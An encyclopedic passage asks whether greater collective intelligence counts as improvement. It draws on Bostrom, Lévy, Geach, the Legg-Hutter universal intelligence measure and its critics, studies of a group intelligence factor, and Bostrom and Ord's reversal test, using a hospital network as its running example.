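# Whether and in what sense greater collective intelligence counts as improvement

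## What "collective intelligence" and "improvement" mean

Collective intelligence is a group's ability to solve problems and reach goals across many kinds of task. Teams, companies, cities and ant colonies all have it to differing degrees. Aristotle argued in the *Politics* that many ordinary people together can do better than a few excellent ones. *Key defining concepts* (Boucher, Hallin and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea from him through the mathematician Condorcet and the philosopher John Dewey to the computer scientists who began to study it under its present name in the 1970s.

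People who study collective intelligence mostly want more of it. But even if a group solves more problems, knows more and has more choices, one can still ask whether that makes the group, anyone's life or the world better. The answer depends on what "collective intelligence" and "better" mean, and both terms are hard to define.

Suppose ten hospitals form a network. Over five years they link their records, let any doctor consult specialists at the other nine about a puzzling case, and check old diagnoses against what patients turned out to have. The network now catches many diseases it used to miss. Nobody would dispute that it has become better at diagnosis, though people might disagree about what follows from that.

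### Solving problems and averaging guesses

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, in its entry on collective intelligence, says that members of a collectively intelligent group process their information through social interaction, and so solve a problem in a way that no isolated individual could. By that account, the most famous story about collective intelligence is arguably not a case of it, although the entry retells the story and lists "wisdom of the crowd" as a synonym. In 1907 Francis Galton reported on about 800 people who had each guessed the weight of an ox. The median guess was within 1% of the truth because the people who guessed too high offset the people who guessed too low. They did not interact to reach that answer; each person guessed alone, and Galton combined their guesses.

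For yes-or-no questions, the mathematics goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. Suppose three of the network's radiologists each look at a scan alone, with a 60% chance of being right about whether it shows a tumour, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right (0.6³ = 0.216) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432), so its chance of being right is 64.8%. With 101 such radiologists, that chance rises to about 98%. Hospitals can use this effect. The encyclopedia entry cites Kurvers and colleagues (2016), who pooled independent judgments to improve the diagnosis of skin and breast cancers.

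But a vote needs a question and a list of possible answers, and somebody has to supply both. The network does much more than vote. A nurse notices that three patients with the same rash work at the same plant, a toxicologist two towns away suggests a test, the laboratory runs it, and the result changes what everyone looks for the following week. Baltzersen's *Cultural-Historical Perspectives on Collective Intelligence* uses the term for this wider activity of solving problems in groups, small or large. In this sense, averaging is one of many techniques a group can use.

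Baltzersen also cites a distinction made by Thomas Malone, who founded the MIT Center for Collective Intelligence. Specialised intelligence is the ability to achieve specific goals effectively in a given environment. General intelligence is the ability to do well at a wide range of tasks and adapt to new surroundings, so researchers measure it by giving groups a variety of tests. A network that improved only at reading chest X-rays would gain only specialised intelligence. The example here assumes a broader gain, in which the network also runs its wards better and adjusts faster when a new disease appears, and uses better diagnosis to represent all of these improvements.

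### A neutral definition and a hopeful one

Some definitions of collective intelligence include something good in the term's meaning, and others do not. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2014) defines it by performance alone. A collective superintelligence is a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system. Ordinary collective intelligence is a lower degree of the same thing. The definition does not cover the system's purpose or its members' welfare, so, as Bostrom notes in chapter 3, it does not imply that a society with greater collective intelligence is better off. Such a society need not even be wiser, if wisdom is the ability to get the important things approximately right. His example is an organisation that can solve nearly any technical problem and still collapses. He warns against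 combining "every normatively desirable attribute" into one concept of mental functioning, as though having one admirable trait meant having them all.

Engineers tend to be neutral in the same way. *Artificial Collective Intelligence Engineering* (Casadei, 2023) describes collective intelligence as a group's capability to act together in a seemingly intelligent way, and cites an account of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. That account doesn't restrict what the goals can be.

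Pierre Lévy, whose book *Collective Intelligence* appeared in English in 1997, gives the term a more demanding meaning. He defines it as "a form of universally distributed intelligence, constantly enhanced, coordinated in real time", which puts people's skills to effective use. Its goal, as Boucher and colleagues quote it, is "the recognition and mutual enrichment of people". He holds that an intelligence that others ridicule, ignore or humiliate is "obviously not enhanced". He also denies that collective intelligence merges individuals into one mass, and says they should grow and become more distinct. The 2004 Spanish edition, *Inteligencia colectiva*, places a chapter on ethics before the chapters on economics and technology.

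The two definitions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same hospitals. Suppose the network had raised its accuracy by making nurses and junior doctors follow a central script and keep their opinions to themselves. Its collective intelligence would have risen by Bostrom's definition, but not by Lévy's, or only in a stunted way, because its staff would have skills that nobody recognised or used. Other definitions fall in between. The policy scholar Geoff Mulgan's, which Boucher and colleagues also report, is "the capacity of groups to make good decisions". It is less neutral than it sounds, because it depends on whose standards determine which decisions are good.

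Lévy's definition is a fair statement of an ideal, but it is poorly suited to finding out whether collective intelligence improves anything, because it assumes part of the answer. Anyone who doubts that the network's progress benefited its staff must also doubt that it was progress in collective intelligence. The neutral definition lets people agree on the accuracy figures while disagreeing about whether the progress did any good.

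### Better as what, for whom, and overall

"Better" needs the same treatment. In *Good and Evil* (1956), Peter Geach pointed out that "good" works more like "big" than like "red". Someone who sees that a distant object is red, and learns from a sharper-eyed but colour-blind friend that it is a car, can conclude that it is a red car. But learning separately that something is good and that it is a car would not establish that it is a good car. A big flea is not a big animal, because the noun sets the standard for size, and the noun sets the standard for goodness in the same way. Geach calls such adjectives attributive. He concludes that nothing is just good or bad; a thing can only be a good or bad thing of some kind, such as a knife, a car or a stomach. The kind need not be admirable. Calling a man a good burglar describes him, but recommends him only to someone who wants a burglar.

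A collective is better as an intelligence, then, if it scores higher by the standards for intelligence, just as a sharper knife is better as a knife. The hospital network has improved in this sense, but a burglary ring that learned to plan would improve in the same sense. People often say "improved" without adding "as an intelligence". *Superintelligence 5*, an online guide to Bostrom's chapter, notes that a collective superintelligence "can be improved" by adding more intellects or organising them better, and "improved" there can only mean improved as an intelligence.

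Geach's point also helps identify a less obvious mistake, which is switching from one noun to another. "The network is better" could mean that it is a better diagnostician, hospital system or employer. Hospitals exist to heal people, so the standard for a hospital includes treatment, waiting times and cost. If a network became a superb diagnostician while its queue for surgery tripled, it might be a worse hospital system than before.

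A change is better for a person or group when it raises their well-being. A woman is better off if the network finds her cancer while surgeons can still remove it, but a man who learns ten years early that he has an untreatable disease may well be worse off. So may a town whose only neurologist has moved to the network's central site. Most large changes have winners and losers, so "better for" is incomplete without specifying the person or group.

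The last sense is better overall, meaning that the whole state of affairs is better, everything counted. People usually mean this when they ask whether society has improved, but philosophers disagree about whether there is such a sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008) calls it goodness simpliciter and notes that traditional utilitarianism depends on it. Geach thought the idea was empty because "event" is too thin a noun to provide any standard of goodness. He argued that Caesar's murder was a bad thing to happen to a living organism and a good fate for a man who wanted divine worship, but that it is senseless to ask whether it was simply a good or bad event. Christine Korsgaard challenges the idea on different grounds in *Natural History of the Good* (2025), arguing that everything good must be good for someone, and that this explains why it is good.

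Someone who follows Korsgaard could still ask whether the gains to the network's patients outweigh the losses to the others. They could use the "agglomerative" theory described in the *Value Theory* entry, on which the good simpliciter is just the sum of what is good for each person. They would need a common scale to add the gains and losses, though, and the entry warns that the theory is far from precise. Other philosophers think the sceptics have failed to make their case. Cosker-Rowland (2015), in *In defence of good simpliciter*, examines their arguments and finds no good reason to abandon the notion. Rowland (2016), in *Reasons as the Unity among the Varieties of Goodness*, argues that good simpliciter, good for and good of a kind all involve reasons for certain people to favour the thing in question. Abma, in *Good-For and Good-Simpliciter*, surveys the conceptual arguments on both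 sides and judges that they have not yet proven decisive. Since the question is still open, "better overall" is usable, but anyone who uses it needs to explain what they are counting.

### Means and ends

Something has instrumental value if it is worth having as a means to something else, as money is, and final value if it is worth having for its own sake, as most people think happiness is. Korsgaard (1983), in *Two Distinctions in Goodness*, argues that philosophers confuse this distinction with another, between things that have their value in themselves and things that get it from some other source. The confusion matters because something can have final value and still get that value from something outside it. For example, a pathologist may value the network's understanding of a rare disease for its own sake, as others value a proof, without supposing that the understanding would be worth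 anything in a universe where nobody cared about it.

In *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, Langton (2007) revises the account in a way that suits hospitals. She argues that to value a thing as an instrument is to value it for its effects, and that a thing can have instrumental value nobody has noticed. Penicillin had such value for millennia before anyone discovered what it could do. Similarly, the network's new skill can be very valuable to patients who have never heard of it.

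Most people would say that a hospital's diagnostic skill has mainly instrumental value, so its worth depends on what it leads to. Being "instrumentally powerful", Bostrom's phrase for intelligent systems, is different from having value overall, because a powerful instrument serves whatever aims its owner has, even if they aren't worth achieving. If an insurer bought the network and used its skill to spot people who were about to fall ill and refuse them cover, the skill would be just as powerful and would have instrumental value for the insurer, but the people refused cover would be better off if the network were less intelligent.

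Korsgaard also distinguishes a thing that is good of its kind from a good kind of thing, such as friendship, books or health. The improved network is clearly good of its kind. It is much harder to say whether collective intelligence is a good kind of thing for a society to have more of.

### Four readings of the claim

The sentence "greater collective intelligence is improvement" could mean that greater collective intelligence always improves matters, that it usually does, that it does so all else being equal, or that it does so by definition. The grammar does not show which is meant, as with "exercise is healthy".

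If the claim is that greater collective intelligence always counts as improvement, one counterexample refutes it, and the insurer is one. Another is a network that becomes so good at finding tiny tumours that its surgeons start removing ones that would never have harmed anybody. A defender might answer that a really intelligent network would have foreseen the needless operations and avoided them. That may be right, but if every bad result is taken as proof that the intelligence was not real, no result can count against the claim, and it is true only by definition.

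"Usually" is a claim about frequency. Testing it would mean comparing many hospital networks before and after they became better at diagnosis, and the insurer's network would be one case among them. The weakness of this reading is that frequencies depend on circumstances, such as who owns hospitals and what they are paid for, so a claim that was true in one decade can be false in the next.

The "other things equal" reading concerns cases in which diagnosis improves and nothing else changes. Philosophers often understand claims about value this way; on one theory in the *Value Theory* entry, "pleasure is good" means roughly that, other things equal, it is better for there to be more pleasure. The insurer example is no objection to this reading, because the owner and the aims changed too. Other things seldom stay equal, though, since better diagnosis by itself lengthens the queue for treatment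 and attracts buyers. The claim also depends heavily on what is held fixed. If aims, owners and budgets are fixed but patients' health can vary, it is a plausible claim about means. If health outcomes are fixed as well, so that exactly the same people recover and die, the extra skill can add only whatever final value it has, and someone who cares about diagnosis purely for the sake of health should say that it adds nothing.

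The claim that greater collective intelligence is by definition an improvement is trivially true if "improvement" means better as an intelligence. It is partly true under Lévy's definition, which includes mutual enrichment. If collective intelligence is just problem-solving ability, and "improvement" means better for someone or better overall, the claim is not true by definition.

Geach argues that someone who wants a knife will normally pick one he thinks is good, unless something else interferes, and that the same goes for horses or thieves. He says this is neither true by definition nor a rough generalisation from experience. He compares it to the fact that most chess moves are valid, because trying to describe a world in which most were not ends in nonsense. A defender of intelligence could similarly say that an ability which normally frustrated its owner's aims would hardly deserve the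 name. This argument ties intelligence to success at one's aims, but it does not address whether those aims are good.

There are five competing views of what makes a more intelligent network or society a better one. On the capability view, a group improves when it gets better at achieving its aims, whatever they are. On the information view, it improves when its knowledge improves. On the options view, it improves when its option set, meaning everything it could choose to do, grows. On the wisdom view, none of these gains counts as improvement unless the group gets the important things right, including which aims to have. On the flourishing view, a group improves only when lives go better, though supporters of this view disagree about whose lives count.

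## What makes one collective more intelligent than another

All five views compare a more intelligent collective with a less intelligent one, so they all need a way to tell which is which. This is easy if one collective is better at everything. More often each is better at something, and then it is unclear whether they can be ranked by intelligence on a single scale, as objects can be ranked by weight.

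### Three hospital networks

Suppose an inspector scores three hospital networks from 0 to 1 on diagnosing patients, running wards and responding to a new disease. The last two columns give each network's weighted average, first with equal weights and then with 60% of the weight on diagnosis.

| Network | Diagnosis | Wards | New disease | Equal weights | Weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
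| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

B leads if the tasks count equally, but A leads if diagnosis counts for 60%. Only the weights differ between the two columns; the networks are the same. If the other two tasks split the remaining weight evenly, A overtakes B once diagnosis counts for more than 40%.

C and B tie on wards, and C is 0.1 ahead on the other two tasks, so C has the higher average under any positive weights. One can therefore rank C above B without choosing weights. The rule is that one group ranks above another if it does at least as well at every task and better at one or more. This gives a partial order, a ranking that can leave some pairs unordered, as it does here for A and B and for A and C.

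Being unranked is different from being equal. If A and B were equal, even a small improvement to A would put it ahead. But if A raised its ward score from 0.5 to 0.55, it would still be better than B at one task and worse at two, so the rule would still not rank them.

A partial order shows that a network has become more intelligent over time if the network got better at some tasks and worse at none. A health ministry cannot use it to find out whether A or B is more intelligent, or how much more intelligent C is than B. A partial order also ranks fewer pairs as tasks are added. If two groups' scores are unrelated from one task to the next, the chance that one of them wins at all three tasks is 1 in 4. With ten tasks, it is about 1 in 500.

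### One number for every agent

Some researchers have tried to find weights that don't depend on anyone's preferences. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turn the neutral definition of intelligence, as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

Here π is the agent, anything that takes in what has happened so far and chooses an action. Legg and Hutter had machines in mind, but they place no limits on an agent's inner workings, so a whole hospital network could count as one. An environment, μ, is whatever the agent deals with. It responds to each action with an observation and a reward, and the rewards define the goal. V(π, μ) is the total reward, at most 1, that the agent can expect in that environment. E is the infinite set of all such environments that a computer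 could simulate.

The remaining symbol, K(μ), determines each environment's weight. It is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment on a chosen "reference machine", in effect a programming language. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one millionth.

Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, partly because infinitely many environments can't all have equal weight, and partly because they think intelligent agents prefer simple explanations. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but that answer would be marked wrong on an intelligence test. Hibbard (2009), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, gives another reason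 for unequal weights. He considers finite environments that never return to an earlier state, and gives all those of the same size the same weight. Every agent then gets the same score, because the past contains no information about the future. He also suggests that longer programs may deserve more weight than shorter ones, the reverse of Legg and Hutter's weighting, because they pose harder problems.

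The formula gives some sensible results. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because it can only play chess. A simple agent that records which actions have brought rewards, and usually repeats them, scores higher. No procedure can compute K in general, so in practice one could only estimate Υ, for example by testing an agent on a random sample of environments. But Legg and Hutter see an advantage in the formula placing all agents "on a single scale", regardless of which other agents exist.

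### The choice of reference machine

The weights still depend on the reference machine, and Hibbard shows how much by constructing one. For any environment, such as a game of chess, we can design a machine on which the one-bit program "1" produces that environment, giving it a weight of 1/2. Every other working program starts with a string of zeros, long enough that all the other environments together weigh less than, say, a thousandth. If the chosen environment is chess, an agent's score is half its chess result plus a negligible amount, so Deep Blue ranks among the most intelligent agents in existence.

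Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, go further, although Hutter helped devise the measure. They study AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score when it and the measure use the same reference machine. They define an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. When the measure uses a reference machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight, AIXI scores close to 0 and some other agents score close to 1. They also prove that any course of action a computer could carry out, including doing nothing, scores near the top under some reference machine. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

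These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory way to pick out the natural ones. One could require that a short program can translate between the chosen machine and a standard one, but then somebody has to choose the standard. Legg and Hutter had themselves warned that changing the machine can change which of two agents ranks higher, though they expected the effect to be small for very capable agents and simple machines.

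Leike and Hutter prove a result that also limits the partial order. For any agent and any rival that at some point acts differently, there is a computable environment that rewards the agent forever for what it does at that point and gives the rival nothing. So if the list of tasks includes every computable environment, no agent ranks above any other, and C no longer ranks above B. The partial order avoids the choice of weights, but it works only if someone chooses a limited list of tasks.

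### Letting the tasks vote

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Samuel Alexander, 2019) proposes comparing two agents without adding up their scores. Each environment "votes" for the agent that earns more reward in it, or for a tie. In the hospital example, wards and new disease would vote for B, and diagnosis would vote for A.

Simple majority voting can go round in circles, as Condorcet, who proved the jury theorem, also discovered. Suppose network D scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on the three tasks, E scores 0.3, 0.9 and 0.6, and F scores 0.6, 0.3 and 0.9. E beats D on two tasks, F beats E on two, and D beats F on two, so the vote yields no ranking. Arrow's impossibility theorem makes the problem general. Suppose a voting rule always follows a unanimous vote, and its ranking of two candidates depends only on how voters rank those two. If the number of voters is finite and there are at least three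 candidates, the only such rules let one voter decide everything. (Alexander's three candidates are "A is more intelligent", "B is more intelligent" and "they are equal".)

Comparing scores in a single environment would be a poor way to compare intelligence. Alexander proves that, for any agent and any single environment, another agent can get the same score by replaying the first agent's moves while ignoring everything it observes, much as a student can pass an exam by memorising the answer key.

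With infinitely many environments, Alexander avoids this problem by using an ultrafilter, a device from mathematical logic that specifies which sets of environments are big enough to win a vote. The empty set never wins, and a winning set still wins if more environments are added to it. For every set, either that set wins or the set of all remaining environments does. The overlap of two winning sets also wins, which prevents circles. If one agent beats a second on a winning set, and the second beats a third on a winning set, the first beats the third wherever the two sets overlap.

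The result ranks every pair of agents, but different ultrafilters can rank the same pair differently. Alexander suggests that the choice of ultrafilter could reflect hidden considerations such as how much risk one is willing to take. The choice is therefore much like the choice of weights. Mathematicians can prove that ultrafilters with no single deciding environment exist, but they cannot write one down. An inspector also cannot use the method, because an inspector can test only a finite number of tasks.

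In Alexander's votes, an agent also gains no more from winning by 10,000 points than from winning by 0.00001. He argues that multiplying all the rewards in an environment by any positive number gives an equally legitimate environment, so the size of a lead means little. This is reasonable for abstract rewards but much less so for hospitals, where saving one more life than another hospital is plainly different from saving a thousand more.

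Whether margins count affects how the intelligence of members relates to that of their team. Alexander describes a case in which two teams each send one member to one type of problem and the other member to the rest. Put some numbers on it, and suppose that the two types of problem count equally:

| Doctor | Surgical cases | Medical cases | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old surgical doctor | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
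| New surgical doctor | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Old medical doctor | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| New medical doctor | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Measured by average score, both new doctors are more intelligent than the doctors they replace. But the new team scores 0.5 on both surgical and medical cases, while the old team scored 0.6 on both, because each new doctor is doing the other's job. Alexander proves that this cannot happen under his voting rule, but also that a team using the rule always ties with one of its own members. His teams only decide which member to follow, so his theorems do not cover groups whose members build on one another's work, as the nurse, the toxicologist and the laboratory did.

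A later paper, Alexander and Pedersen's *Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence*, questions whether real numbers are fine-grained enough to measure intelligence. It describes an environment in which an agent loses all its reward if it ever takes a forbidden action. One agent takes the action on 1% of turns and another on 99%. Over an infinite future, both will take it at some point with probability 1, so the expected total reward is zero for both. With a specially chosen reference machine, Legg and Hutter's formula also gives both a score of zero, although the first agent is better for any finite task. Alexander and Pedersen solve the problem with a number system that includes infinitely small quantities. Their example is as contrived as Hibbard's, but it shows that two agents can have the same score without being equally good.

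### Whether groups have a general factor

A defender of a single scale might appeal to test data. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a "general factor", the one underlying score that best accounts for the differences between people across all the tests. If groups also have a general factor, lopsided groups like A should be less common and the partial order should rank more pairs.

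Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, tested this on 699 people. In their first study, 40 groups of three worked together for up to five hours on tasks that included visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgments, planning a shopping trip and typing. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.28. The first factor accounted for 43% of the variation and the next for 18%. With five tasks, the first factor accounts for at least 20% even when the scores are unrelated, so 43% is less impressive than it sounds. A correlation of 0.28 lets the partial order rank somewhat more pairs of groups. If scores follow a bell curve, it raises the chance that one of two groups beats the other on all of three tasks from 25% to about 39%.

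The groups then played draughts against a computer. A group's score on the general factor correlated 0.52 with its result in the game, while its members' average intelligence had no statistically significant link to that result. A second study, of 152 groups with two to five members each, found similar factors and used an architectural design problem as the final test. Again, the group factor predicted the result and the members' average intelligence did not. Groups scored higher on the factor if their members were good at reading emotions from people's eyes, and lower if a few people did most of the talking.

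Credé and Howardson challenged these findings in *The Structure of Group Task Performance* (2017). According to *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, a 2025 paper that reviews the dispute, they reanalysed data from six studies and found that the factor explained limited variation and that scores on the different tasks were not strongly correlated. In the World Economic Forum's *We've just uncovered a surprising fact about teamwork* (2017), Credé argues that a team's performance depends on several things, including leadership, communication and decision-making skill, and that no single factor can predict it. Woolley, Kim and Malone published a reply, *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, in 2018.

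*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) is the largest analysis so far, pooling 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. It found strong support for a general factor. According to a summary by Carnegie Mellon University, how a group worked together was about twice as important for predicting the factor as its members' individual skill. The team included Woolley and Malone, who had proposed the factor in 2010, so the analysis was not an independent check.

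Other results are less favourable. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, combined eight independent samples with 857 groups and found a correlation of only 0.26 between the factor and performance on a separate task. That is half the figure from the first study and means the factor accounts for about 7% of the variation in performance. Barlow and Dennis, also covered in the 2025 review, found no dominant factor in groups that communicated by text, although *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* had reported one in 2014. Graf-Drasch and colleagues, whose work is described in *High-performing teams* (2024), offer a possible explanation. They argue that a single factor fits tasks with a clear structure, such as logic puzzles, but that performance splits into several dimensions when groups have to plan, be creative or deal with conflict.

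Even some of the factor's supporters now describe several abilities rather than one. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025) also analysed 22 studies and 1,356 groups, and found strong support for a hierarchical model with factors for collective memory, attention and reasoning. Small groups that are good at one well-defined task probably tend to be good at others, but the tendency is modest. Whether it holds for companies or countries is unknown, since these experiments used small groups that worked together only for hours.

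Even a strong general factor would not show how much each task should count. In Woolley and colleagues' first study, the factor correlated 0.86 with the visual puzzles and 0.80 with typing, but only 0.42 with moral reasoning and 0.38 with brainstorming. The method gives the most weight to tasks whose scores correlate most with scores on the other tasks, whether or not those tasks matter much, so a group could raise its score by typing faster while its moral judgments got worse.

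### Speed, numbers and quality

Groups can also differ in how they become good at a task. Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, and the distinction also applies to lesser degrees of intelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A collective superintelligence combines many smaller minds. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, just as humans can do things that other animals cannot. A hospital network could improve in any of these ways, by reading scans faster, hiring more radiologists, or coming up with explanations that nobody there could have thought of before.

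Each form suits different problems. Adding minds works best when a problem splits into parts that people can work on at the same time, as when a thousand radiologists divide up a thousand scans. They could not divide up an argument in which every step depends on the one before. In an example *Superintelligence 5* gives, a person who worked ten times as fast would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once would be only a little faster than one.

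Communication is another obstacle. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk, and a hundred people form 4,950. Some problems also need one mind to grasp a whole idea, and extra members may not help at all with these. A million chimpanzees would not produce a proof in geometry, however well they cooperated. But as the guide points out, groups often include people with different knowledge and approaches, and can do more productive thinking than one person.

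These differences give another reason to doubt a single scale, because a large group and a brilliant small one may each solve problems that the other cannot. Bostrom partly answers this doubt by separating what a form of superintelligence can do directly from what it can do indirectly, by first creating the other forms. A large collective, for example, might develop faster or deeper minds and then use them. He thinks all three forms have the same indirect reach. If so, the differences between them might matter less in the long run, although a hospital facing an epidemic this month can use only the abilities it already has.

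### Many dimensions and a bad history

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) reject a single scale of intelligence in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They hold that intelligence is "high-dimensional and relational", and that human intelligence is already a property of groups. They point to language, which lets each generation build on earlier knowledge without having to rediscover it, and to writing, law and bureaucracy. They argue that a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand their role in the wider economy, but that the system he worked in was "functionally more intelligent than he was". They also report that AI models trained to reason produce something like a debate between several points of view, and that this accounts for the models' greater accuracy on hard problems.

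The argument that intelligence is social is stronger than the argument that it has many dimensions. Evans and colleagues cite Woolley and colleagues' 2010 paper to support the idea that intelligence comes from interaction. The paper does support that, but its main finding was a single dominant factor. Having many dimensions also makes clear rankings rarer without ruling them out. Evans and colleagues rank the grain system above the scribe, and C ranks above B on three dimensions.

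Stephen Cave (2020) objects in *The Problem with Intelligence* that the concept of intelligence is value-laden, because people have long used it to justify hierarchies. Men claimed the right to rule women, and colonisers the right to rule the people they colonised, on the grounds that they were more intelligent. Scientific racism later presented such claims as measured facts. Galton, who reported on the ox, also coined the word "eugenics". Cave thinks this history still shapes how people talk about AI, for instance when they assume that a more intelligent machine would naturally dominate.

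This history raises two problems for comparing collectives. Calling a society more intelligent can suggest that it deserves more power, which does not follow. Also, if the people who design a test belong to the society that scores highest, they may have chosen tasks that their society happens to do well. Legg and Hutter accept a version of this second point about ordinary intelligence tests, whose weights they say reflect "our culture, values" and theoretical outlook. They turned to computation to escape that influence, but the choice of reference machine brought part of the problem back.

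### What a defender of a single scale can answer

A defender can point out that people often use weighted averages. A price index combines the prices of bread, rent and fuel, and it is useful even though other weights would give a different figure. The possibility of an index that tracks only saffron is no reason to abandon price indices. Hibbard's chess machine is a similarly odd choice, and it does not show that sensible weights are equally arbitrary.

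Different sensible weights also often produce the same ranking. A modern hospital network would outscore a hospital from 1850 under any weights a doctor would take seriously, because it is better at diagnosis and most other tasks. The partial order cannot rank A and C, but if wards and new diseases share the remaining weight equally, C leads unless diagnosis counts for more than about 56% of the total. An inspector could publish that threshold along with the scores, and readers who would never give diagnosis that much weight could conclude that C is the more intelligent network.

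A defender can reply to Cave that people can misuse a measure of something real. Rulers have also used differences in wealth to justify their power, but some countries are still richer than others. "More intelligent" means better as an intelligence, and a defender can insist that this neither gives a society the right to rule nor makes it worth more. This reply answers the first problem that Cave's history raises better than the second, because it gives no reason to trust the people who choose the tasks.

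The defender of a single scale needs to say what it is for. A ministry worried about epidemics has good reason to give new diseases more weight, and a charity that funds cancer screening has good reason to give diagnosis more weight. Each can use a single scale, but their scales will differ. More testing could make the scores more accurate, but it could not settle how much a missed tumour matters compared with a slow response to an epidemic. People who disagree about that can accept every score in the table and still disagree about whether A or B is more intelligent.

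## The view that greater capability is improvement

The first of the five views is the capability view, where "capability" means only success at whatever aims a group has. (The economist Amartya Sen uses the word for something different, a person's real freedom to live in ways they value.)

Capability, rather like money, is useful to nearly anyone who has aims. A student who doesn't know what she will want at sixty still has good reason to save. Similarly, a society that can't foresee its next epidemic, or what later generations will care about, has good reason to get better at solving problems.

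Capability also makes possible outcomes that would be better for almost everyone, so even someone who cares only about good outcomes should want it. People had wanted to be free of smallpox for centuries, but in 1750 no ruler, however kind or wise, could have rid the world of it. By 1980, when the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated, people had learned to make a vaccine that survived tropical heat, find each outbreak and vaccinate the people around it, and run a campaign that both the United States and the Soviet Union supported.

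This shows that a more capable group can do better, not that it will. A gain in capability is a possible improvement if the group could use it to reach a better outcome than any it could reach before. It is an actual improvement if the group does reach a better outcome. A town makes a possible improvement when it buys a fire engine, but if nobody learns to drive it, fires will do as much damage as before. People who hold the capability view need some reason to expect possible improvements to become actual ones.

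### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, offer an indirect reason for this view. They imagine a safe and affordable way to raise human intelligence, and ask whether the long-term consequences would be good on balance. Nobody can calculate this, so people rely on intuition, and many expect the consequences to be bad because cleverer people might get bored sooner, compete harder or invent worse weapons. Bostrom and Ord suggest that anyone with this intuition should ask whether it would be good to make everybody slightly less intelligent. Hardly anyone thinks so, but a person who thinks both changes would be bad must believe that the present level of intelligence is better than the levels just above and just below it, which would be a remarkable coincidence.

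In general, people who think it would be bad either to raise or to lower some quantity owe an explanation of why no change could help. If they have none, we should suspect status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. Bostrom and Ord cite a study of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Of those with reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the other group, 58.3% chose to keep theirs and 5.8% chose the more reliable service.

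The test also applies to groups, because Bostrom and Ord mean it for any quantity that varies continuously. Suppose a health minister opposes linking more of the hospital network's records because she thinks a more capable network would do more harm than good. She should ask whether unlinking some of the records that the hospitals already share would be good. If she thinks it wouldn't, she needs to explain why the present number is best.

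There is sometimes a good reason to keep a quantity at its current level. Evolution may have tuned it, as it tuned the size of the heart relative to the body. Changing it may take more money and effort than it is worth, which could be a reason for the United States to keep its miles and pounds. The possible losses may be much larger than the possible gains. Or someone may hold that we have a duty only to benefit people who will exist anyway, not to create people whose lives would be better. Bostrom and Ord argue that none of these reasons justifies opposing greater human intelligence. The evolutionary argument is even weaker for hospital networks, since natural selection has had no time to tune them, but the argument about the difficulty of change may be stronger, because reorganising hospitals is expensive and often goes wrong.

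Bostrom and Ord add a "double reversal test" to take account of costs and risks. Suppose a poison gets into the water supply and will slightly damage everyone's brain, but a gene therapy can permanently raise intelligence by just enough to compensate. Surely people should use it. Many years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave everyone more intelligent than they were at the start. Anyone who finds it absurd to poison the water again to prevent this has accepted a world in which the therapy has made everyone more intelligent, and it is hard to see what would have been so bad about using the therapy without the poison.

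In practice, the reversal test is good at exposing a fear of intelligence that is really a fear of change. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that it has no force against people who think less of something would be better. Their example is the philosopher Michael Sandel, who opposes genetic enhancement and seems to think parents already have too much influence over what their children are like. They also accept that the test is less decisive for large changes, because a wide range of levels is more likely to contain an optimum than a narrow one.

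### Knowledge and quality of life since 1950

Heylighen and Bernheim argue in *Global Progress* that historical evidence shows greater capability usually leads to actual improvement. They define progress as a rise in the quality of life as people experience it, and they rely on surveys of life satisfaction. Education, measured by literacy and school enrolment, correlates most strongly with satisfaction across countries, and it has spread almost everywhere over the past century. World life expectancy rose from 46.1 years in the early 1950s to 64.7 in the early 1990s, and IQ scores rose by about 3 points a decade in the 20 or so countries with data.

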